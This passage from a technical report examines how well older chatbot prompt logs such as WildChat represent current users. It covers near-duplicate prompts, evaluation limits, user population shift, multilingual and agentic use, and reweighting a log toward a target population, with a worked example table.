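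Repeated requests may account for part of the gap. Seegmiller and Preum kept only unique prompts, but that leaves near-duplicates, and they report seeing one high-volume template several times in their own reading. An oracle may therefore have been trained on almost the same request it was tested on. Repetition may also explain some of the differences between places. In the published examples, both Pennsylvania prompts ask for scripts about American college sports, and both Massachusetts prompts ask for "vividly detailed" stories, so a few prolific writers could have produced much of what looks like a regional difference. Some of the difference also comes from language, since one of the Paris prompts is in French.

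However, near-duplicates can't easily explain everything. Loss rates varied little between pairings, with a standard deviation of about 4 points for user groups, so even groups of light users must have lost heavily. Seegmiller and Preum used random samples to show what MAUVE looks like without a shift, but they give no such baseline for the loss rate, which would require comparing two models trained on separate random samples of the log. If that comparison were also lopsided, the cause would be the procedure rather than the users.

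Several other limits affect what a developer can conclude:

- GPT-4o was the only judge, and the only safeguard described against favouring the first or second answer is an instruction to avoid doing so.
- With 100 prompts, a 44% loss rate in a single pairing has a margin of error of about 10 points. The averages are much firmer, and this hardly matters for a rate of 88%.
- The models were small and trained for one pass on 10,000 examples, or 5,000 for places, using a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. A larger model with broader training might cope better, although the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones.
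- Hashed addresses stood in for users. Someone who changed networks could count as a late arrival after months of use.

Seegmiller and Preum also didn't test mixtures of groups, which most developers train on. A model trained on a broad mix that includes some of the test group's prompts might lose far less often. The time result is therefore the most useful for planning, and the other two are better treated as reasons to test a model on its intended users.

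### New users and new kinds of work

Prompts can change because people change their habits or because different people arrive. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the arrival of different people mattered more on Copilot. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individual users, and differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times as large. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up, but this is a running total, which can only rise, so it doesn't show that their usual requests had changed. A developer refreshing a log therefore needs prompts from new users as well as newer prompts from existing ones.

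The same OpenAI post reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. An English-only version of WildChat leaves those people out. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of messages are multimedia requests, such as making or analysing images. Text logs contain requests for images but not the images that people now upload.

Logs from 2023 and 2024 are also of little use for training a model to work as an agent. The chatbots had no tools, so users pasted in code and asked what was wrong with it. Someone using a coding agent today might type only "the login tests fail, fix them". That prompt is nearly useless without the project's files, and a training example also needs the commands the model ran and their results. Adding newer prompts to an old chat log doesn't supply the files, commands or results. A developer needs recorded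 sessions, or projects in which a program can check whether the tests now pass.

Logged prompts can also lack long documents. Vicuna-13B, the default model for LMSYS-Chat-1M, was trained only on short texts, so its users had little reason to paste in a long contract. WildChat contains long pasted documents, unless a length filter has removed them.

Newer public logs only partly help to represent later users. In WildChat-4.8M, most of the largest templates appear after September 2024, so the newest prompts are the least likely to come from people. The 2025 Arena conversations still come from people comparing models, and the ShareChat conversations come from people who chose what to share.

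Donated histories avoid some of these problems. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as the 2025 study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations, dating up to February 2026, from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Participants exported their whole ChatGPT history, so the data show how they used an ordinary product rather than a research site. Personal use accounted for 55–64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. But all the participants did paid online microtasks, and two thirds were men. A developer would also have to check the release terms before training on these conversations.

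### Comparing a log with current prompts

The best way to check whether logged prompts represent later users is to collect a sample of prompts, with permission, from the people the model will serve. Two thousand prompts, one per person, would be a reasonable start. The developer can then clean the sample the same way as the log, sort both into the same categories, and compare each category's share.

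The sample of current prompts can also provide a baseline if it is split in half. The MAUVE score between the halves measures how similar two samples from the same users look, and the score between one half and an equally large sample of the log can be compared with it to see how far the log is from current use. Reading a hundred prompts from each set is also worth the hour it takes, because you can't tell from a single score that one set is full of image templates.

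If the log has the right kinds of prompts in the wrong proportions, the developer can reweight it. For a category with share $p_k$ in the log and $q_k$ among current users, each prompt gets the weight

$$w_k = \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The table uses Hicke and Tomlinson's figures for occasional users to illustrate a hypothetical case, a developer training a model for Copilot's audience on WildChat.

| Subject | WildChat, $p_k$ | Copilot, $q_k$ | Weight |
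|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% | 0.16 |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% | 0.35 |
| Food and drink | 0.9% | 2.6% | 2.9 |
| Home and car | 1.2% | 4.9% | 4.1 |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |
| Everything else | 61.2% | 80.7% | 1.3 |

Uneven weights make a dataset less informative, because a few prompts count for a lot. A common estimate of the number of equally weighted prompts that $n$ weighted ones are worth is

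$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_k q_k^2 / p_k}$$

In this example, 100,000 prompts are equivalent to about 65,000. Sampling in the right proportions without repeating any prompt leaves far fewer. The log has only 600 travel prompts, and they must make up 3.2% of the sample, so the sample can't exceed 18,750 prompts.

Reweighting also assumes that prompts within a category are interchangeable. WildChat's travel questions may come from people planning a novel, while Copilot's come from people booking a hotel. The developer needs to add newly collected or synthetic prompts if the two sets still look different after reweighting, or if a category has only a handful of prompts or none, because reweighting can't add prompts that the log lacks.

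A developer without users yet can weight its prompts to match published data on how people use another product. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) offers downloadable figures on ChatGPT use up to September 2026, broken down by subject, by country and by whether the use is for work. The figures are proportions, with no prompts included, so they can guide the weighting but don't show how people phrase their requests. They also leave out business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so they are a poor target for a workplace or programming product.

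The developer can test whether the adjustment was worth making by training one model on the original log and another on the adjusted log, with the same teacher and number of examples, and comparing their answers to current prompts kept out of both training sets. Training a third model on a second random sample of the original log would provide the control that LENS lacks. If the model trained on the adjusted log beats the first model by no more than the third does, the adjustment has made no measurable difference.
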